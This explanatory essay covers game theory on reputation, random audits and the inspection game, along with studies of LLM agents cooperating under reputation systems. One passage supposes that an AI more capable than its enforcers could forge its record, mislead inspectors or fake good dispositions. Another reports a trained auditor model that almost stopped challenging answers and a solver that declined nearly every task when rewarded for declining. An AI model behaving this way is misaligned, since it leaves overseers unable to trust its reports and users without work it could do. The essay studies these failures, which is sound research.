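# Reputation, auditing and institutions as constraints on self-interested agents

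## Why self-interested agents need binding, and what could bind them

Reputation, auditing and institutions are ways to get agents to keep bargains they would gain by breaking. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs, and researchers in game theory, economics, biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence study what holds them to a bargain. The smallest version of the problem has two agents who trade a service.

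### A trade between two agents

A translator and a bookkeeper agree to swap work. She will translate his letters and he will do her accounts. Both deliver on Friday, and neither sees the other's work before handing over their own. A proper job costs the person who does it 1 unit of effort and is worth 2 units to the person who receives it. A sloppy job costs nothing and is worth nothing. Say that each of them starts the week with 1 unit. Their positions at the end of the week, hers first, are then:

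| | Bookkeeper does the work | Bookkeeper skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Translator does the work** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Translator skimps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If he does a proper job, she ends with 2 by working and 3 by skimping. If he skimps, she ends with 0 by working and 1 by skimping. Either way, skimping leaves her one unit better off, because her choice changes nothing for her except her own effort. The same is true for him. So both skimp and each ends with 1, when each could have had 2 if both had worked.

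This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers who must each decide whether to confess. Game theorists call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". The numbers come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for LLM agents (programs that act through a large language model). Nearly all the agents defected when they played a single round. Any situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is a *social dilemma*.

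The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only their own payoffs. The translator doesn't need to think the bookkeeper is dishonest, or have any opinion of him, for the argument to apply.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*). Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. An agent who departs from it by cooperating drops from 1 to 0, whereas an agent who departs from mutual cooperation by defecting rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and in this case both agents would do better under mutual cooperation.

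Some obvious remedies don't work. One is to take turns, so that the second agent acts after seeing what the first did. David Hume described this case in the eighteenth century, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he offers none, and both lose their crops. It also doesn't help to let the agents talk beforehand without committing to anything, to let one of them commit to a move in advance, or to have a third party recommend moves to both. Tewolde and colleagues set aside all three because defecting remains the better move whatever the other agent does. Self-interested agents need binding in the sense that a remedy has to change what they can expect to get by cheating.

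### What repetition adds

Now suppose the two trade every week. After each week, the probability that they trade for another is δ, the *continuation probability*. Neither knows in advance which week will be the last. If they did, the argument below would fail for that week, then for the week before it, and so on back to the first.

This opens the way to *direct reciprocity*, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. The harshest form of it goes by the name of grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. Against a partner who plays this way, an agent that always cooperates can expect

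2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats gets 3 this week and then 1 in every week that follows, or

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

Cheating gains the agent 1 extra unit now and loses it 1 unit in every later round, so it is no longer worthwhile once the agent can expect at least one later round. At δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, steady cooperation is worth 10 and cheating 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 2.9 and cheating about 3.4, so cooperation fails. Waiting a few rounds before cheating doesn't change this, because the agent faces the same choice in every round as long as both have cooperated so far. If a favour takes c from the giver and gives the receiver b, the threshold for δ is c/b,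 so cooperation can hold at a lower δ when the favour takes little from the giver and benefits the receiver a lot.

A threat deters cheating only if the agent making it would carry it out. The threat to defect for good is credible because once both agents have switched to defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theorists call a plan *subgame perfect* if it remains an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which somebody has already cheated.

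Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends the partnership. The best-known alternative is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. With these payoffs it deters cheating at the same threshold of one half, but its threat is less credible. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players punish each other in turn, and the one whose turn it is to punish might do better by cooperating instead. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments that he ran, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined. In a close replica of his tournaments some twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of fifty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that how well a strategy does depends on which others it meets.

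The underlying result predates the tournaments. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described the grim strategy and noted that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite.

### The folk theorem and its weakness

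Grim trigger is one of many equilibria of the repeated game. The *folk theorem* shows that if the future matters enough to the players, almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off on average than permanent defection is an equilibrium, because each can threaten to abandon the pattern if the other does. The two traders could cooperate every week, or two weeks out of three, or she could cheat every fifth week and he could put up with it because objecting would leave him worse off.

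Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to skimp forever, neither gains by doing a proper job, however close δ is to 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem that also covers reputation, mediators and contracts, and they note that everyone defecting throughout remains an equilibrium under each of these arrangements. In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) made the stronger point that, over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, requiring play to be in equilibrium rules out almost nothing that an observer might see.

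So the folk theorem offers less assurance than it first appears to. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but whether it happens depends on what each trader expects of the other, which the theorem leaves open. If the traders cheated each other for ten years, an observer could not conclude that they were irrational or that δ was too low.

### "Self-interested" and "bounded"

A *self-interested agent* is a person, firm or program that chooses whatever best serves its own goals, whatever those goals are. The term describes how the agent chooses and doesn't imply malice or greed. Two relief charities, one devoted to malaria and the other to clean water, can face the same payoff table if each gains by quietly using up a shared warehouse that both need. Their payoffs are lives saved, but they still end up with 1 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group whose members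 rationally pursue any goals at all may meet with less success than if they had not.

In game theory, the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about, including conscience and sympathy. If the translator cared about the bookkeeper, her payoffs would be different. Cooperating takes 1 unit from her and gives him 2, so if she valued each of his units at more than half of one of her own, she would do better by doing the work properly, and there would be no dilemma. Changing what agents want is therefore an alternative to binding them, but it helps the bookkeeper only if he can count on the change having happened. Tewolde and colleagues raise this difficulty for LLM agents, because prompts and training that make an agent kinder depend on the goodwill of whoever deploys it.

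A *bounded agent* has limited memory, computing power, information or resources, as every real agent does. Direct reciprocity draws on all four. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, start from the observation that people find it hard to remember past dealings accurately, especially over long periods. This is a small problem with one partner, but in a market of 1,000 traders, a full record of how each has treated every other would have 999,000 entries, even without dates.

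In a game with a known last round, players too simple to count down to it can keep cooperating where more capable players would stop, so cooperation doesn't always increase with ability.

The watcher's limits matter just as much. The bookkeeper could hire a second translator to redo every letter and compare, but that would cost about as much as the original job, 1 unit, which is all he gains from the trade. Checking everything would leave him no better off than if he hadn't traded. So watchers have to check a sample, rely on signs of quality that are easy to check, or trust somebody else's word, and a self-interested agent can take account of which they do. The agent's advantage over the watcher in memory, speed and resources matters as much as how able either of them is.

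### What the two-agent result lacks

The threshold of one half depends on three unstated assumptions in the story of the two traders: that they meet again, that each can see what the other did, and that neither can walk away. The same arithmetic shows how much each assumption matters.

Retaliation deters cheating less when partners change. Suppose the translator works each week for one of N clients, drawn at random, and only a client she has cheated retaliates. Cheating still brings her 1 extra unit, but she is now punished only in weeks when she draws that client again. At δ = 0.8 she can expect four more weeks of work, and so 4/N more meetings with the client she cheated. With more than four clients, she gains by cheating. With a hundred, δ would have to exceed 0.99 to deter her. People have long been said to be more courteous in villages than in cities, and to tip better in restaurants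 they will return to.

Hidden acts weaken retaliation even between two fixed partners. The bookkeeper hired a translator because he can't read the language, so he may never learn that a letter was bad. If he discovers each sloppy job with probability q and never mistakes a good job for a bad one, the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + q). If he discovers one bad letter in ten, δ must be at least 0.91. At δ = 0.8, he must discover at least a quarter of the bad letters.

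If a translator can leave each client she cheats and find a new one who knows nothing about her, she collects 3 every week, and the threat of future retaliation does not deter her. But the freedom to leave also protects honest players. In versions of the game where either player may opt out for a payoff between 1 and 2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a player facing a cheat does better by opting out. However, it is then stable for both players to opt out, so the trade may never take place.

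### Five answers

The five views below disagree about what could replace retaliation when the victim can't retaliate effectively alone. Most of them start from an objection to one of the others.

The first view is that reputation is enough. If strangers can learn how an agent has treated others, they can punish it for mistreating them by refusing to cooperate with it. This is called *indirect reciprocity*. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a teaching unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, likens these sanctions to a crowd-sourced form of the punishment that sustains cooperation in repeated games.

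Advocates of inspection object that an agent's record contains only what somebody noticed. They want *audits*, costly checks of what agents actually did, with *sanctions* heavy enough that cheating leaves an agent worse off on average even when most of it goes undetected.

Others think that agents need an *institution*, a set of rules together with roles for judging and enforcing them. They argue that until someone has settled what counts as a sloppy translation, who hears the dispute and who collects the fine, records and penalties only give whoever controls them a way to harm others.

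A more radical proposal needs no third party. If agents can predict, simulate or read one another's decision procedures (*mutual modelling*), each can cooperate only with partners it expects to cooperate in return. An agent that plans to cheat then loses its partner's cooperation before it has cheated, even if the two meet only once.

The fifth view is that all such outside constraints fail once the agent is more capable than those who enforce them. Such an agent can forge its record, steer the inspector away from what matters, win over the judge or fake the disposition its partners look for. Only its own goals could then keep it from defecting.

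## The view that reputation is enough

A translator with a hundred clients gains by cheating one of them because only he will retaliate, and she may never meet him again. If the clients talk to each other, the other ninety-nine can retaliate too. People who think reputation is enough believe that this talk can mostly replace courts and inspectors, and that nobody needs the power to fine her.

Reputation is attractive as a constraint because the punishment is easy to carry out. Somebody has to impose a fine, and somebody has to pay to collect it. With reputation, a client who has heard about the sloppy letters just doesn't do her accounts. That saves him a unit of effort, which a self-interested client would want to save anyway, since he expects nothing good from her in return. He doesn't have to know what her goals are or why she cheated.

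Reputation also works in places where the law barely reaches. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the game theory, gives several examples. In two shantytowns in Lima, residents lent each other more when they had stronger ties, including ties through mutual friends, which fits the idea that a defaulter risked losing those friends. On eBay and Airbnb, strangers thousands of miles apart often deal with each other only once, and courts get involved only in the worst cases.

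### Punishment that spreads by itself

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, asked how much the members of a community need to know about each other for community enforcement to work. His first answer was that they need to know only what they have experienced themselves.

Traders in this version meet at random, can't recognise one another, and see only how their own partner behaved. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe this setting as "minimal information transmission". Each trader cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everybody from then on. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the trader who started it. A trader who foresees this and cares enough about the future won't defect first.

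The number of defectors can at most double each round, so the contagion takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a market of 1,000 and at least twenty in a market of a million. With the payoffs of the translator and the bookkeeper, the threshold for δ is about 0.93 in a market of 1,000, based on a rough calculation that treats the spread as smooth rather than random. If only victims retaliated, the threshold would be 0.999.

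This result is remarkable, but it's hard to believe that any real market works this way. A single slip sets off the punishment, and innocent traders suffer nearly all of it. In 1994 Glenn Ellison found a partial fix, in which the traders occasionally start afresh when they all see some public signal, so that one mistake doesn't ruin the market for ever. But this doesn't work when some traders never cooperate. Wolitzky reports a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, in which each trader has a small fixed chance of being someone who always defects. However small that chance, and however patient the other traders, average payoffs approach those of universal defection as the market grows. In a market of 1,000, a chance of one in 200 means that about five traders defect from the first round onwards. One more defector hardly changes what anybody else sees, so the other traders have little to lose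 by defecting too.

The same result holds even when traders can recognise each other, if any given pair rarely meets. Each round, a trader learns only what that round's partner did, so finding out about all the traders takes roughly as many rounds as there are traders, and any punishment comes too late to deter.

If partners can tell each other before they trade what they think of everybody else, the information exchanged at each meeting grows with the size of the market. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is then possible again under fairly mild conditions. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the reputation view, because the cooperation depends on traders passing on opinions about named individuals and requires no enforcer.

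### Labels

Kandori's second answer was to give each agent a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, which the community revises systematically. Agents look only at their own label and their partner's. With suitable labels, the community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome, which extends the folk theorem to strangers.

A simple label for the two traders' game has two values, clear and marked. A trader who cheats a clear partner becomes marked. In the next round the marked trader has to do a proper job while the partner skimps, and then the mark comes off. The partner stays clear because the rule required skimping.

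At δ = 0.8, this one round of penance is enough to deter cheating. Honest work is worth 10 in total. Cheating brings 3, then 0 in the round of penance, and then honest trade again, for a total of 9.4. A marked trader will also do the penance, since from that point on doing it is worth 8 and putting it off for a round is worth 7.4. The partner is willing to punish because skimping on somebody who works brings 3.

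Labels also save much memory, since a market of 1,000 traders needs only 1,000 labels instead of a record of every trader's dealings with every other. But somebody has to update the labels correctly, which requires knowing both what a trader did and to whom.

### Image scoring

Biologists came to the same problem by asking why people help strangers who will never be able to return the favour. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a very simple label, a numerical score. One agent, the donor, can give up a payoff of c to give another agent, the recipient, a benefit of b. The donor's score goes up by one after helping and down by one after refusing. Agents help recipients whose score is high enough.

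They also derived a condition for this to protect cooperation. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that nearly everyone in the population is a discriminator, meaning someone who helps unless they know that the recipient's record is bad. Take c = 1 and b = 3, with each agent giving once and asking once per round. A discriminator receives 3 and pays 1, which leaves 2 per round. A cheat pays nothing, and once its record is bad it receives 3 only from donors who don't know about it, or 3(1 − q) on average. The discriminator does better when

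2 > 3(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

In general the condition is q > c/b. If half the donors know the cheat's record, the cheat averages 1.5, which is less than the honest agents around it get. If only a quarter know, it averages 2.25, which is more than they get.

This calculation ignores the chance that the game will end. If another round follows with probability δ, the condition becomes δq ≥ c/b. The translator's work has c = 1 and b = 2, so at δ = 0.8 her clients must know her record at least five times out of eight. The condition no longer depends on the number of clients, which was decisive when only her victims could retaliate.

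### Just refusals

Image scoring is flawed because it can make people who follow its rule look like cheats. Suppose Carol, a known cheat, asks Bob for help. Bob refuses, as a discriminator should, and his score falls. Dan then sees Bob's bad score and refuses to help him, so Dan's score falls too.

Suppose agents look only at each other's last move. If Bob refuses to help Carol, he saves 1 now but loses 3 next time if the donor knows about it, or 3q on average. If he is self-interested, he will therefore help her whenever q is above one third. This is the same inequality as before, so if donors know enough to make helping honest people worthwhile, they also know enough to make helping cheats worthwhile. But if everybody helps Carol, she has no penalty for cheating. Image scoring therefore gives agents a reason to have a good score but no reason to act on anybody else's.

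The economist Robert Sugden had described a better rule in 1986, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Everybody starts in good *standing*. An agent loses it by refusing to help somebody in good standing, but not by refusing somebody in bad standing, and can regain it by helping. Under this rule, Bob can refuse Carol and keep his unit without losing his good standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched for every rule of this general type that works. In *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004), they let an agent's new reputation, good or bad, depend on its old reputation, on the recipient's reputation and on whether it helped. This gives eight situations to judge and so 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. They combined each with the 16 possible ways of deciding whom to help, which makes 4,096 combinations, and looked for those that keep cooperation high and that no other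 way of behaving can invade. Eight stood out, and have been called the *leading eight* ever since. They agree on five of the eight judgments:

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | After helping | After refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies |

The three entries that vary can each be "Good" or "Bad", which gives eight combinations. The "Good" in the right-hand column repairs image scoring by letting a good agent who refuses a bad one stay good. The "Good" in the second row lets a cheat earn forgiveness by helping someone in good standing, much like the penance in the label example.

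The drawback of these rules is that an observer must know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act, and that reputation depends on an earlier judgment about somebody else. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each person, and their result can fail when opinions are private or noisy. There is also some evidence that people don't take the recipient's reputation into account. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2001) studied groups of students that included planted players who never gave. The way the others treated students who refused to give to these players fitted image scoring better than standing.

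### The Maghribi traders

The historical case that advocates of reputation cite most often is that of Jewish merchants from the Maghreb, who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century through agents in distant ports. An agent could misreport a price or keep part of the takings without the merchant seeing it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, count the case among several prominent examples of cooperation that a community enforces for itself. Many of the merchants' letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo.

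The economic historian Avner Greif read these letters as evidence of a coalition, most fully in *Contract Enforceability and Institutions in Early Trade* (1993). On his account, members hired only other members as agents, passed on news of misconduct in their letters, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member until he made amends. They didn't blame anyone for cheating a known cheat. This is the standing rule, which was first written down some nine centuries later. Greif's best-known example is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom other traders accused of embezzlement around 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily broke off dealings with him.

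Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed nearly all of this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition acting collectively, and that the merchants used courts to enforce their agreements and did business with outsiders. In his reply, *The Maghribi Traders* (2012), Greif held that much of their legal evidence did not concern overseas agents, and that the documents as a whole show courts playing only a marginal role in disputes involving such agents.

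If few of the merchants' letters mention lawsuits, perhaps the courts didn't matter, or perhaps the prospect of a lawsuit was enough to make agents settle. An agent who pays up after a boycott may have feared both the boycott and a lawsuit. The letters do show that merchants wrote to each other about agents' conduct and that a bad name could hurt an agent far from home. But they can't show that reputation would have been enough without courts, as the claim that reputation needs no enforcer requires.

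### What a good record is worth on eBay

Online sales let researchers offer the same goods under different seller records and compare the prices. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues did this in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer in vintage postcards, with a long and almost spotless record, sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under one of several new identities he also ran. Across 200 pairs, buyers were willing to pay more for the lots from the established identity, a difference of 8.1% of the selling price.

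So a good record is worth money, but it is less clear whether a premium of 8.1% is enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose a seller accepts payment, sends nothing, and loses the whole premium as a result. He gains the full price of one item and loses 8.1% on each later sale, so he should expect cheating to lose him money only if he expects to make more than twelve further sales of similar value. A professional dealer will easily make that many, but somebody clearing out an attic may not.

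The team also ran a smaller experiment, comparing new sellers who had one or two negative ratings with new sellers who had none. Buyers paid the same for both. This is a problem for the theory, which assumes that a bad record hurts a seller. Perhaps buyers already expected so little of newcomers that one or two complaints didn't lower their expectations further. In that case the premium reflects the value of a long history more than the penalty for cheating, and the worst outcome for a cheat with a ruined record is starting again as a newcomer.

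eBay also isn't an example of reputation without a centre. The company doesn't fine anyone for a bad rating, but it collects the ratings and displays them to every buyer. Wolitzky sees only two ways to sustain cooperation when the population is effectively infinite: the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, or everyone has access to some central source of information about their current partner.

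### LLM agents with reputations

Researchers can run a small society of LLM agents with a reputation system, then run it again without one. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using a system they call RepuNet. Their main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the prisoner's dilemma, prompts described ten agents as rational and self-interested and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative.

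Only the two agents in an encounter see what happened. Afterwards each writes an assessment of the other and of itself, with a score between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep the other as a possible partner. Each agent can also gossip to a listener of its choice, who rates how credible the gossip is. Ren and colleagues tested three scenarios: the prisoner's dilemma, joining a community energy-saving programme, and investing money with a trustee. They ran each scenario five times, then repeated the runs with parts of the system removed. The table gives the share of cooperative choices over the last five rounds.

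| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The effect is very large, and in the prisoner's dilemma it also appeared with Qwen3 plus (0.95 against 0.10) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.95 against 0.25). In the bottom row, half the agents had instructions to be altruistic, but only 9% of choices were cooperative, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too.

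But cooperation barely falls when gossip is removed and agents know only what happened to them personally. Most of the effect seems to come from agents remembering their own partners and dropping the bad ones, which is direct reciprocity with the option to leave. The system also has each agent write down how others probably see it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this exercise from the effect of others' actual opinions. So RepuNet is good evidence that LLM agents cooperate more when they keep track of each other, but much weaker evidence that strangers' reports can constrain a self-interested agent.

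In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test of that claim. Their prompts described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with no interest in anyone else's payoff. Nine agents played a donation game in which a donor who gave lost 1 and the recipient gained 5. Each of the 36 pairs met only once, so no agent could repay or punish a partner directly, and each agent was the donor four times. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and then posted a message about it for everyone to read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

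The researchers tested eight models and told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely. Without the messages, six of the models never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With the messages, cooperation ranged from 60% for Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0 to 98%.

These agents seem to have been responding to incentives, because they stopped cooperating when the incentives went away. In a version with a known last round, players have reason to defect in that round and therefore in every earlier one. There, the four models that the researchers class as reasoning models cooperated between 0 and 2% of the time, with or without messages. GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time, which looks more like a habit of being nice than a response to reputation. It would be hard to distinguish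 the two in a test that used only GPT-4o mini, and most of RepuNet's results come from that model.

The wording of the messages mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which digit meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with full sentences. Kandori's theorem and the leading eight require only a label with two values, but they assume that everybody knows what the labels mean, whereas these agents had to work it out from what others wrote.

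The results varied a lot outside the donation game. In a game where investors entrust money to a partner, DeepSeek's reasoning mode went from investing nothing to investing 70% of its funds once agents could post messages. Kimi K2 invested nothing with or without messages. Reputation also increased cooperation much less in CoopEval, the tests by Tewolde and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation with public messages is an equilibrium when the agents' discount factor, which corresponds to δ, is at least c/b, or 0.2 in their game. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. The proof requires recipients to report truthfully. In the cooperative equilibrium a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what she posts, so she is indifferent between telling the truth and lying. If reporting took even a little effort, she would do better to stay silent, and if the donor offered her something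 for a favorable report, she would do better to give one even if it was false.

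## The view that inspection and penalties are needed

Reputation reflects only what people have noticed. A bookkeeper who can't read the translations of his letters may recommend a translator who has been sending out nonsense in his name, and his praise will win her more clients. Advocates of inspection therefore want someone to check the work itself occasionally and fine those who cheat. Because checking is expensive, much of the theory concerns how little of it is enough to deter cheating.

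### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offender as somebody who compares what a crime brings in with what it is likely to cost. Let g be the gain from cheating, a the probability that an audit catches it, and f the fine. A self-interested agent complies when

g < a × f.

Skimping on a letter saves the translator 1 unit. If the fine is 4 units, the audit rate has to exceed 25% to deter her. Her expected fine for each sloppy letter is 1.2 units at a 30% audit rate, but only 0.8 at 20%.

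At δ = 0.8, retaliation needs the same detection rate as a fine of 4, because without the bookkeeper's cooperation she would lose 1 unit a week for an expected four more weeks. Unlike retaliation, a real fine also works on somebody he will never meet again.

Auditing only a sample also makes checking worthwhile for the bookkeeper. Redoing every letter would use up his whole gain of 1 unit, while checking 26% of them uses 0.26 and leaves him 0.74. With a fine of 40, he could check fewer than 3%. Becker pointed out that if offenders respond only to the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

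Few people want to go that far. Auditors make mistakes, and a fine of 400 for one letter would ruin an honest translator whose work an auditor misjudged. If the fine for a minor error, such as a sloppy comma, already takes everything she owns, fines also can't deter her from worse errors. Auditors' mistakes weaken deterrence too, because they penalize honest work. Suppose an audit condemns 90% of bad letters but also 10% of good ones. If she is audited, honest work then lowers her chance of a fine by only 80 percentage points, so the audit rate has to exceed 31% instead of 25%.

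### Why audits should be random

If the bookkeeper checks every fourth letter and the translator knows it, she will translate those letters properly and skimp on the rest. If he instead picks letters at random, at a rate slightly above one in four, she will translate them all properly, and he will have only slightly more checking to do. He has to pick the letters after she has finished the work, or she will wait to see which ones he picks and skimp on the others.

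Economists worked this out for loans and insurance, where one side knows how much money there is and the other has to pay to find out. Robert Townsend named the problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his basic contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects his books only if he says he can't pay it, which is roughly how debt and bankruptcy work.

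Suppose a merchant's stall earns 10 in a good month and 4 in a bad one, and he owes his investor 6 after a good month and 2 after a bad one. He has no reason to report a bad month as good, so the investor needs to check only reports of bad months. If she checks all of them, the merchant never lies, but she pays for an inspection after every bad month. She can instead check at random and take everything the merchant has if she catches him lying. After a good month, he keeps 4 if he is honest. If he lies, he keeps 8 if she doesn't check and nothing if she does. Checking slightly more than half of the reports of bad months is therefore enough to make honesty more profitable on average.

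Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png generalised the point in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989). They found that the best schemes audit at random and reward agents found to have told the truth. The reward makes sense because it goes only to honest agents, whereas leniency towards unaudited reports also benefits liars.

### When the auditor has a choice

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), Becker traced his interest in crime to a decision about where to park. He was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia, so he weighed the chance and size of a ticket against the price of a car park, and parked on the street. As he walked on, it occurred to him that city officials had probably made similar calculations.

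This matters because Becker's condition treats the audit rate as fixed. A self-interested auditor checks only if checking is worth the trouble, and that depends on how many agents are cheating. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out the standard model, the *inspection game*. Keep the gain of 1 and the fine of 4, and suppose that an audit costs the auditor 1 and that catching a cheat earns her 2. The agent's payoff comes first:

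| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cheats** | −3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If the agent always cheats, the auditor will check. If she always checks, he will comply, so she will stop checking, and then he will cheat again. Rauhut and Junker compare this to a penalty kick in football, where a kicker who always shoots left makes the goalkeeper's job easy. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

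Let s be the share of agents who cheat. An audit earns 2s on average and costs 1, so the auditor is indifferent when s is one half. The agent is indifferent when the expected fine, 4a, equals his gain of 1, so the audit rate is one quarter. In general,

share cheating = cost of an audit / reward for a catch,

audit rate = gain from cheating / fine.

The fine doesn't appear in the first equation, so doubling it to 8 still leaves half of the agents cheating and halves the audit rate to one in eight. A heavier fine deters agents at first, but auditors then find fewer cheats and cut back on checking until cheating is worth the risk again. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result around 1990, and it is now known as the *paradox of penalties*.

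Raising the auditor's reward, by contrast, reduces cheating but doesn't change how often she audits. If a catch earns her 4 instead of 2, cheating falls to one quarter. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives affect only what the other side does.

The paradox arises only if the auditor decides case by case whether to inspect. If she could commit to inspecting 26% of the time, whatever she expected to find, every agent would comply, as Becker's condition predicts. But she would then be spending money to inspect honest people, and on any given day she would do better not to inspect. A larger fine therefore helps only if something makes her keep to her audit rate.

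It also helps if the inspector keeps the fine, because the fine then rewards her as well as punishing the cheat. With an audit cost of 1, a fine of 4 leaves a quarter of agents cheating, and a fine of 8 leaves an eighth. The danger is that she also gains by convicting innocent agents.

### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied the inspection game to language models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. The solver's temptation, Ω, is whatever ordinary training has taught it to gain from a persuasive wrong answer. Let D be the difference between its reward for passing an audit and its reward for failing one. The auditor earns R for a catch, pays A for each audit and loses E for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

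audit rate = Ω / D,

share of honest answers = (R − A) / (R + E).

With Ω = 1 and D = 4, the auditor checks 25% of answers. With R = 4, A = 1 and E = 1, the solver is honest 60% of the time. Doubling D cuts audits to 12.5% but leaves honesty at 60%. Raising honesty to 90% requires increasing R, the reward for a catch, from 4 to 19. Complete honesty is impossible as long as audits cost anything, because the auditor would stop checking if the solver were always honest.

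Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that models learning by small steps may not settle at this equilibrium. They propose to keep changing the rewards during training, so that neither model finishes adapting to a fixed set.

They tried this on programming problems, with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. After each of 80 stages of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to high scores. A correct program the auditor left alone scored 1, an error it caught scored 0.5, declining to answer scored 0.1, and an error it missed scored −1.

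The researchers compared this adaptive scheme with three baselines. Two trained both models with fixed rewards, and the third trained only the solver. The researchers call it hallucination when the solver submits a wrong program, and the table gives the share of all attempts on 200 held-out tasks in which this happened.

| Training | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 61.9% |
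| Solver only | 62.2% |
| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

Under the fixed default rewards, a check midway through training found that the auditor declined to challenge 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the mechanism behind the paradox, in which correct programs became so common that auditing was no longer worthwhile. This may be only part of the explanation, because the solver was still submitting wrong programs on about 60% of held-out attempts, which left many to catch. The default rewards also deducted 2 points for an invalid test and gave only 1 for catching a wrong program, so an auditor that often wrote invalid tests could score better by not challenging, however honest the solver was.

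Most of the gain under adaptive rewards seems to come from the solver declining tasks it would have failed. When forced to answer every task, the trained solver got 58% wrong overall and 86% wrong on those it would have declined. Declining the right tasks is useful but not trivial to teach. In a further run that trained only the solver and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the time.

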